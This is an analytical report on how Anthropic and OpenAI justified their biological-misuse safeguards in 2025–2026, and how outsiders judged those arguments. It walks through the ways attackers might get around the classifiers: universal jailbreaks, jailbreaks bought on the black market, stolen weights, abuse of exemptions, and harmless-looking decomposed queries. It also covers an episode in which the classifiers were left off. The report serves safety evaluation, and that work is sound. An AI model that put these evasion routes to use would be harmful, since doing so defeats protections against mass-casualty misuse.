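# AI developers' claims that their biological-misuse safeguards are sufficient, and how outsiders judged them (2025–2026)

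## Why biological risk came to be managed by safeguards

In AI safety, biological misuse means using an AI model to help make or release a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have to decide before each release whether this risk is low enough, and most publish their reasons. Until the spring of 2025, the usual reason was that the model could not help an attacker enough to matter. From May 2025, these four companies began to argue that their best models might be able to help, but that safeguards would keep attackers from getting that help.

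*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, on how biological threats differ from nuclear and radiological ones. Access to materials is less of a barrier for biological threats, so security depends more on how few people have the laboratory skill and the knowledge, which a language model can supply.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

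In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published on his monitoring site AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman distinguishes two ways to show that an AI system is safe. A developer can claim that the system has no dangerous capabilities to misuse (an inability claim), or that its safeguards reduce the risk of a release to a level the developer's own policy allows, whatever the system could do without them (a sufficiency claim).

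Inability claims and sufficiency claims need different evidence. To support an inability claim, a developer tests the model on hard biological questions and tasks, preferably in a helpful-only version (one without refusal training or filters), and argues from the results that an attacker would gain little. This argument does not rely on safeguards, so it still applies if someone jailbreaks the model (prompts it in a way that gets past its safeguards) or steals its weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy). A sufficiency claim depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to break them, for as long as the model is available.

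Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are hard to establish through testing, because tests show only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because people keep finding better tools and techniques for getting more out of a model after its release.

Once a model reaches a capability threshold set in its developer's own policy, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's threshold is CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic must then apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which cover both the use of the model and the theft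 of its weights. OpenAI's threshold is "High" capability. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The next level, "Critical", is for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without a human. Google DeepMind's warning covers all CBRN weapons, and xAI's covers biological and chemical ones. AI Lab Watch interprets all four companies as being concerned with a substantial boost to extremists, not to states.

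### Why "not capable enough" stopped convincing people

As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident they were safe to deploy. It said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology, but that it was on the cusp of systems that could.

AI Lab Watch had already argued that the companies' test reports did not support their claims about the generation of models that included OpenAI's o3-pro, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It objected mostly to missing reasoning. OpenAI reported strong results for o3 on four biology tests, most of them at or above the expert baseline, but did not explain why the model still fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Neither company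 said what result would have changed its conclusion.

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined whether the same reports, from eight developers, showed that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had reached or passed expert level on most of the public ones. The hardest, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting in the virology laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and according to AI Lab Watch, leading models outperform almost all of them.

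Many of the other tests were too opaque to interpret. For example, Anthropic ran a trial of how much its model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and set the threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%.

Sceptics also point out that no written test measures access to a well-equipped laboratory or the manual skill that people acquire only at the bench. Ho and Berg think the importance of manual skill is somewhat overrated, but they agree that the published tests did not settle either issue and that physical trials are probably necessary. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that this remained plausible, so Anthropic was largely justified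 in adding protections.

Their most useful observation is that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This largely explains the timing of the shift. As long as models did badly, developers could use cheap written tests to support the claim that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Once models did well, the same tests were inconclusive, and better evidence would require expensive laboratory studies that do not fit a schedule of frequent releases.

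### The change of argument, May to August 2025

Anthropic moved first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. It had released its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, its baseline, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the new model did clearly better on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not been able to rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3, though it had not determined that it did. The company explained in its announcement that its policy requires ASL-3 for any model that it has not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

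Anthropic still relied on the older argument, an inability claim, when it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models released that day, Sonnet 4 had also improved, but not enough to need ASL-3.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. The company had already said that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level in biology. It treated this launch as High, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the release to report its tests and safeguards, states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

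The test results show why OpenAI hesitated. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It scored below the median expert on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depend on a wide search of the literature and that the earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts then each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They saw a large benefit for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI said it made the classification because its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and a series of gains that each looked minor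 could take a model past it.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, presented this willingness to classify without definitive evidence as an example for other developers to follow.

In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, in nearly the same words it had used for its agent. Google DeepMind said that month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous capabilities, and xAI said the same of Grok 4, which it had released in July. In June, Ho and Berg had found nothing from xAI on whether it tested for biological risk. Treating models this way has since become routine, and OpenAI was still doing so in August 2026, when it classified updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High.

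When a developer applies safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether its model is over the threshold, a successful jailbreak is dangerous only if the model turns out to be over it. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Even if the safeguards in these early cases failed, the model might not have been capable enough to be dangerous. Developers could not prove this and did not formally rely on it, and it becomes less likely with each more capable model. Developers also still argued that their models lacked the capabilities that define the next level up. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on the understanding that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, and the experts whom OpenAI hired to probe ChatGPT agent for help with new weapon designs rated none of their sessions as Critical.

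### The usual protections

Developers combine several safeguards because each fails in known ways. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists these safeguards and their limits.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, though jailbreaks can get past it and further training can undo it. Classifier guards are separate models that check inputs or outputs in real time and block dangerous content, but they also add some delay and block some legitimate science. With monitoring, the company looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, including a dangerous request split into innocent-looking pieces, so that it can investigate and ban the account. Vetted access lets scientists whom the company has checked bypass some of the blocking.

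Rapid remediation means finding and fixing a safeguard failure after release, before anyone can use it to cause harm. Anthropic aims to do this within days to weeks. Securing the model's weights keeps outsiders from running a copy on their own machines, where the developer's filters and monitors would not apply.

### The six parts of a sufficiency claim

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote down what an argument that safeguards are sufficient must contain before they needed to make one. OpenAI calls for a safeguards report with four elements: the ways severe harm could occur, each matched to the measures against it; details of how well those measures work; an assessment of the remaining risk; and any notable limitations of the information. Anthropic sets seven criteria for deployment under ASL-3: threat modelling, defence in depth, red-teaming (testing safeguards by trying to defeat them), rapid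 remediation, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and coverage of models that run on a partner's systems. The two lists overlap heavily, and a complete argument built from them has six parts.

| Part | What the developer has to state | What the 2025 policies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might cause what harm, and by what route | Anthropic: a "compelling case" that it has mapped the threats and routes sufficiently |
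| Attacker assumptions | The adversary's skill, time, money, number of accounts and number of queries | Anthropic: tests that reflect "realistic access levels and resources" |
| Safeguards | Which protections are in place, and what each should catch | OpenAI: measures that make the model hard to exploit, catch misusers in time, or limit access to trusted people |
| Evidence of strength | How the protections performed under attack | OpenAI: for each safeguard, a way to measure its efficacy and a level it must reach |
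| Risk tolerance | How much remaining risk the developer accepts, put so that a result could exceed it | Anthropic: evidence, named in advance, that would show the system within "the accepted risk range" |
| Verdict | Whether the remaining risk falls within the tolerance, and who decided | OpenAI: a recommendation from an internal advisory group and a decision by company leaders |

The parts depend on one another, and the attacker assumptions matter more than their place in the list suggests. Suppose, as an invented example, that skilled testers need 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a dangerous domain. That might be a serious obstacle for a lone attacker with one account and a few free weekends, but not for someone who can buy or copy the finished jailbreak. The delay also gives more protection if the company spots the new jailbreak in a day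 than if it takes a month. Anthropic's policy sets no fixed number of hours and no pass mark for red-teaming, on the ground that the right mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how quickly the company can respond. That is reasonable, but readers cannot tell from the policy alone which red-teaming result would count as a failure.

The policies are least specific about risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly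 acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other company. In 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar clauses, while AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had none.

The company itself decides at every stage whether its safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI may seek independent expert opinions and outside stress tests of the safeguards, but its framework does not require outsiders to agree before release.

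## Anthropic's written argument that its protections suffice

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it published its reasons for thinking that the new protections against misuse were good enough. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a shortened version of an internal document. In it, Anthropic decides what its own standard requires, describes how it expects an attacker to use a model, and goes through the ways around the safeguards one at a time.

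### What "robust to persistent attempts" requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, required ASL-3 safeguards for deploying a model past the CBRN-3 threshold. For misuse, those safeguards had to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The policy did not quantify this requirement. Anthropic argues that it could not have, because nobody has yet established that AI helps people build CBRN weapons, so there are no real-world statistics from which to calculate the probability of catastrophe or the expected damage.

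Anthropic therefore reads the standard qualitatively, as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" on those paths. Under this reading, only the harm that AI adds counts, measured against the tools attackers had in 2023. Anthropic defends the reading by saying that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, and that the purpose of the standard was to end that.

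Anthropic rejects two stricter readings of its policy, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and another requiring its safeguards to work 100% of the time on the paths it has identified. It argues that the policy never requires perfect safeguards, and that the rules on monitoring and rapid remediation only make sense if safeguards sometimes fail. The policy also calls for "proportional" and "iterative" measures, and Anthropic thinks extreme precautions would bring too little benefit to justify the burden and would take effort away from other safety work.

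These are good reasons not to demand perfection, but one of the policy's own criteria requires more than "significant obstacles". It requires red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A significant obstacle can still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance of success. In an appendix, Anthropic lists its test results beside this criterion but does not separately argue that they meet it.

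### Why long projects make universal jailbreaks the main concern

The argument depends most on Anthropic's expectation that a non-expert would take weeks or months to build a weapon and need "substantial and persistent guidance" from the model throughout, involving dozens of queries. Anthropic formed this view after consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop. In its companion report on activating ASL-3, it adds that the work requires a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and often has one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts.

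If this is right, most jailbreaks are of little use to an attacker. A jailbreak that works on one question may not work on the next, and one that makes the model vague or inaccurate will not get a beginner through a process that often goes wrong. The attacker needs a jailbreak that works across the whole subject and keeps the model's answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and treats both universality and effectiveness as matters of degree. In its announcement of the release, Anthropic said that the ASL-3 measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks, or to stop people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information.

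The premise also explains why Anthropic puts so much weight on fast repairs. A jailbreak that stays open for a few days covers only a small part of a project that lasts for months. But this reasoning fails if an attacker can get most of the benefit in an afternoon. Anthropic itself raises the possibility that someone might use the model briefly to draw up a very helpful plan, then carry it out over months with no further help. The company says it cannot have a confident view of how likely this is. It "provisionally" leaves such cases out of its main analysis, arguing that someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a short exchange. That may well be true, but to set short exchanges aside, Anthropic would need to show that they add little, not only that continuing advice is better.

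Anthropic also assumes that the attacker wants the kind of weapon its classifier guards are built to detect. When Opus 4 came out, the guards covered only biological weapons, a narrower range than the CBRN-3 threshold covers. Anthropic considers it highly likely that scenarios fitting both assumptions account for most of the risk.

### Seven routes to sustained help

With those assumptions in place, Anthropic lists seven ways in which an attacker might still get months of help.

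| Route | Anthropic's reason for thinking it unlikely or rare (May 2025) |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses a universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search turns up | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| The attacker discovers a private universal jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before the many people who look for jailbreaks to report or post them |
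| The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market | The seller would have to deal only with buyers who keep it secret, the attacker would have to be one of them, and the purchase itself could expose the attacker |
| The attacker abuses an exemption for trusted users, or steals the login key of someone who has one | Anthropic vets these users, monitors their usage, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements |
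| The attacker steals the model's weights | Security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| Someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy widely available | The thief would also have to spread the copy without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
| The attacker asks questions that look harmless and pieces the answers together | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block attempts of this kind |

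Anthropic argues at length about only the first route. It considers this route the most likely because public universal jailbreaks already defeat the refusal training of most AI models, so an attacker would have a fairly easy time without classifiers.

Anthropic's reasoning about private jailbreaks depends on other people finding them before an attacker does. To speed up the search, Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which in 2025 paid outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that a top-quality jailbreak that took a skilled tester 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. The bounty gives people who look for jailbreaks for money a reason to go to Anthropic first, but it does not deter someone who wants to build a weapon. The argument also requires that different searchers tend to find the same jailbreaks. If there are many, an attacker could find one that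 nobody has reported. The 2025 document does not estimate how many there are.

Anthropic's reason for dismissing harmless-looking questions is the weakest of the seven. Anthropic relies on having designed its classifiers to catch these questions, but it needs evidence of how often the classifiers succeed.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", and to make the model's answers at least somewhat worse. This forecast is the closest thing in the document to a number that events could contradict.

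Anthropic argued that intensive red-teaming had found very few such jailbreaks. It said people had limited incentive to look for them, because the classifiers blocked a narrow range of content and scientists with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. It expected to learn of new jailbreaks through its bug bounty, its own red-teaming and hired firms that watch forums and black markets. It said retraining the classifiers could often fix one within 1 to 10 days, and it expected each fix to make other jailbreaks harder.

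Whether the forecast holds depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic fixes jailbreaks. If jailbreaks do not overlap, the share of days on which one is available equals the average time each stays open divided by the average time between new ones. If fixes take one day, a new public jailbreak could appear every 5 to 10 days and the forecast would still hold. If they take 10 days, a new one could appear only every 50 to 100 days. Anthropic expected that some attacks would expose fundamental weaknesses and take weeks or months to fix. A single jailbreak that stayed open for 60 days would account for all the jailbreak time the forecast allows in 300 to 600 days.

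At the forecast rate, an attacker whose project lasts 60 days would have an effective public jailbreak on 6 to 12 of those days. Dozens of queries could fit into even one of them. The attacker could therefore still ask enough questions, but would have to save them for days when a jailbreak works.

How much this sets back the project depends partly on how the days of access are spaced. An attacker who gets them all in one block has to guess in advance what will go wrong later. With a single day every 5 to 10 days, an attacker whose experiment fails has to wait a few days for advice, which is a tolerable delay in a two-month project. This level of access is harmless only if intermittent help is not enough to succeed. Anthropic offers no direct evidence for that, and the short planning session it left out of its main analysis is a reason to doubt it.

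Another obstacle for attackers is that jailbreaking may worsen the model's answers. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks it had found appeared to degrade the model, and that in a small trial, people using a model jailbroken with one of them did no better than people who had only the internet. But the company warns against assuming that this applies to every jailbreak. It adds in a footnote that a jailbreak that degrades the model only slightly might still count as highly effective, and that the company often cannot tell whether the degradation is slight.

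Without classifiers, an attacker could expect to find a working jailbreak on any day, so the forecast implies that attackers would have access on 80% to 90% fewer days. That is a significant obstacle in the ordinary sense, and it fits Anthropic's reading of its standard. But the chance of a successful attack would not necessarily fall by the same amount. Anthropic also does not explain why access on one day in five would be acceptable when one in three presumably would not be. It thought that if jailbreaks turned out to be far more common than forecast, it would very likely notice and be able to "consider costly remediations".

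### Where Anthropic concedes weaker protection

Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats where a small amount of guidance is enough and threats that involve a different approach to CBRN weapons from the ones it has focused on. It still expects to reduce the risk from brief exchanges, because the classifiers are meant to block every dangerous use regardless of length, but it says it is harder to be sure of this.

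Anthropic judges both kinds less likely than the threats it has focused on, and says the standard, as it reads it, does not require strong assurance against them. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on its threat models, because the standard covers the most likely paths and Anthropic decides which paths those are. It keeps the details of that decision internal. The company acknowledges that it may have misjudged the relative likelihoods.

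Anthropic also lists developments that would make it revisit its argument, including new evidence about how long an attacker needs access, effective public jailbreaks, leaked credentials, and signs that jailbreaks are worth more on the black market than the bounty pays. If a change could materially weaken the argument, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic describes possible responses, such as stronger classifiers, but calls them examples, not commitments.

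### A new policy and a new standard in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) called the safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report", the forerunner of a series in which it would assess the risk from all its models every three to six months. The new policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry.

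Anthropic also admitted that its capability thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" because high scores on quick tests do not establish how large the risk is, much as Ho and Berg had argued in 2025. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported had not settled the question either.

For biology, version 3.0 recommends that a developer of a model past the threshold make a "strong argument" that using its products or stealing the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic concluded that it met this standard, though it was still unsure whether its best models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were past the threshold.

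The 2026 standard is better in one respect, because it addresses whether attackers become more likely to succeed, which is what the public needs to know, while "significant obstacles" describes what the company has done. But Anthropic supported this stronger conclusion with largely the same argument as in 2025, including the same assumption about dozens of queries over weeks or months and the same doubt about short exchanges.

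In the nine months since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak. The firms it pays to watch private forums had found none either, though Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right forums. On this evidence, the forecast of one day in 5 to 10 had been pessimistic.

Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that testers reported privately, but said they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", without saying how long. The delays did not count against the forecast because none of these jailbreaks was publicly known, but they suggest that a public one might have stayed open longer than the company assumed in 2025. Anthropic quoted its old forecast and concluded that effective public jailbreaks "are rare", but gave no new number.

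In 2025, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, a slower check of past conversations by more powerful classifiers, as one way to detect jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". This change matters most for catching attackers with a private jailbreak, who have no reason to report it and may never mention it on a forum. But Anthropic had also raised the top bounty to $45,000, and more than 100 testers were taking part each month.

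Exemptions from the classifiers had become more significant. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without classifiers to any authorised user on the US government's secret and top secret networks. It now called abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", where in 2025 it had said only "unlikely". It also conceded that an attacker might plausibly find a private jailbreak, but argued that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also block others that nobody has reported. This partly answers the objection that there may be many different jailbreaks. The list of routes had grown from seven to eight, and Anthropic redacted the new one.

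Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible". It said this was true both of the risk its models add on top of the risk from other developers' models and of the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

### CB-1 and CB-2

In 2026, Anthropic began calling its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 replaces CBRN-3. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 still covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but only with known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons.

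In the same summary, Anthropic judges "CB-1 threshold likely crossed" for Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in that model's system card, published in July. The company has therefore lost most of the safety margin it had in 2025, when a jailbroken model might still have been too weak to help.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This reasoning is only as sound as the case for the older models' protections, which relies on the February report and, through it, on the assumptions of May 2025.

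For new weapons, Anthropic still relies on the claim that its models lack the dangerous capability, but it has changed the threshold for that capability. In its policy log for 26 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.3 and described the change as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, compares the two wordings in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old threshold was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic called this a clarification. On the face of it, though, a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its scarcest members could have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

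Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that this conclusion depends mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. The conclusion therefore rests largely on human judgement, with few automated results that others could compare across models.

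### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, rated the risks from both known and new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty about the new ones, according to a news story on the trading site Webull. The rating for known weapons had risen from "very low but not negligible". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) noticed that the company had also retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

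The same report disclosed a serious lapse. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

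This was much less dangerous than leaving the classifiers off for the general public, since outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but it fits poorly with the written argument. In 2025, Anthropic had said that a period in which the classifiers were down and harmful answers got through would be worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. On this channel, the classifiers were off for eleven months. None of the seven routes in the 2025 document covers a channel where the company failed to turn on its safeguards. In February 2026, during the lapse, Anthropic said it regularly checked that its classifiers blocked the same content on Amazon's and Google's cloud services as on its own platform. Those checks evidently did not cover the contractors' platforms, and the exemptions Anthropic counted that month did not include the contractors.

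Anthropic has also now seen real attempts at misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case of misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

Anthropic now claims that its leading models could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon, that its safeguards keep the resulting risk low, and that the models cannot yet replace the experts needed to make a new weapon. This is more explicit than its claim in May 2025, which was only that it could not rule out the first capability and had put significant obstacles in the way. It has also become more open about exemptions and failures, but less explicit about the strength of its safeguards,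 replacing its one numerical forecast with the word "rare". Its overall risk ratings are no easier to check. thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and without them outsiders cannot tell how much more risk Anthropic was accepting in August than it thought it was accepting in February.

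## OpenAI's written argument that risk is "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI's standard is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's "robust to persistent attempts". In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. It also commits to "show externally" that the safeguards meet this standard, which it has tried to do in its system cards since July 2025.

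### What "sufficiently" means

For High capability in biology, the risk in question is a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks by non-state actors using known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI could have defined "sufficiently minimize" as keeping that rise below some level, but it does not define the phrase at all. The closest it comes is circular. It can establish that it has sufficiently minimized the risk by showing that it has "sufficiently addressed" every plausible known way of causing severe harm, using one or more of these claims:

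- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI can stop or catch the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale, and within an acceptable time.
- Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

OpenAI does not say what scale of harm would be unacceptable, or how much time would be acceptable.

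The framework is more concrete about evidence. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how long it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. It also abandons re-running capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. It calls that practice flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a plain question may still answer a disguised one. But the suggested measures are examples, not a checklist, and OpenAI chooses the pass mark for each safeguard itself.

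The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the model's capability, the threat model, the safeguards report, and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Because SAG considers this baseline, it could accept safeguards it would have rejected a year earlier if a competitor has since released a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections.

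The SAG has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, can make decisions without it, and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. In practice, then, OpenAI's leaders decide whether a risk has been "sufficiently minimized," though a board committee oversees their decisions and the board may reverse them.

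### How OpenAI expects an attacker to proceed

OpenAI first had to apply the standard in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. In the system card, OpenAI describes two ways its models could contribute to biological harm. In the first, which the High threshold covers, a model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. In the second, which outside experts raised during threat modelling, a model helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats.

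The second pathway goes beyond what the framework requires at this level, because the framework covers experts only at Critical, and only for new threats. OpenAI deserves credit for including experts with known threats, but this made its argument harder to make, because experts need less help than novices and are more likely to notice wrong answers.

OpenAI then worked with outside experts on a "weaponization lifecycle", a model of how attackers might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, which sorts dozens of techniques by phase. OpenAI used the model to identify critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would greatly slow or end the attempt, if it is common to several types of attacker, and if AI would play a central part in completing it. Semi-critical steps are also common and AI can help with them, but some attackers could skip them.

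With this approach, OpenAI only has to reliably withhold help with the steps an attacker cannot skip, rather than everything an attacker might find useful. The approach works only if OpenAI has identified those steps correctly. Readers cannot check this because OpenAI leaves the steps out of its public summary to avoid helping attackers.

OpenAI concludes from the lifecycle that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion two months earlier, and both companies use it to justify concentrating on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, but does not publish those assumptions. It says it will revisit them if conditions change, for example if cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, become more common.

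The conclusion also fits the first pathway better than the second. A novice may well need months of troubleshooting, but an expert stuck at one step might need only a few good answers. OpenAI gives no separate estimate for experts.

### Robustness, enforcement and access control

OpenAI makes three claims for the agent's safeguards, adapted from the framework's list.

OpenAI's robustness claim is that with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A two-tier monitor also checks all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the response is too dangerous to show. An attacker would have to get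 past both the refusal training and the monitor.

OpenAI's enforcement claim is that if dangerous help still reaches a user, the company will detect it and respond before it leads to severe harm. Automated systems and human reviewers look for these users and ban them, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.

The access control claim is that extra security further reduces the risk of someone stealing a helpful-only version of the model. The framework's third claim was instead about the trustworthiness of the people OpenAI gives access to. The change is understandable, since OpenAI could hardly vouch for every ChatGPT user, but its argument that it has limited misuse by ordinary users now depends entirely on robustness and enforcement.

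Enforcement can do less than the claim suggests. A ban stops an attacker from getting more help through that account, but the attacker keeps what they have already learned. Unless the police step in, a ban prevents harm only if the attacker still needs the model. This again assumes a project that relies on the model for weeks or months.

Enforcement may also fail in the same cases as the monitor. OpenAI used a single classification of dangerous biological content to train the model, build the monitor and find accounts for human review. If that classification wrongly treats some kind of request as harmless, all three safeguards could miss it.

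### The claim that users "cannot cause severe harm"

OpenAI's robustness claim is much stronger than Anthropic's claim to have put significant obstacles in an attacker's way. Anthropic's claim could still be true if attackers occasionally got through, but a single breach would disprove OpenAI's.

Read literally, the claim is about causing severe harm, not obtaining dangerous answers, so only a catastrophe would clearly refute it. On that reading, it would be useless for judging whether a release is safe. The framework's version is more useful because it gives a reason why users cannot cause the harm, which is that they cannot elicit the capability. A reproducible jailbreak that gave detailed, accurate help through the critical steps would refute that version even if no one were hurt.

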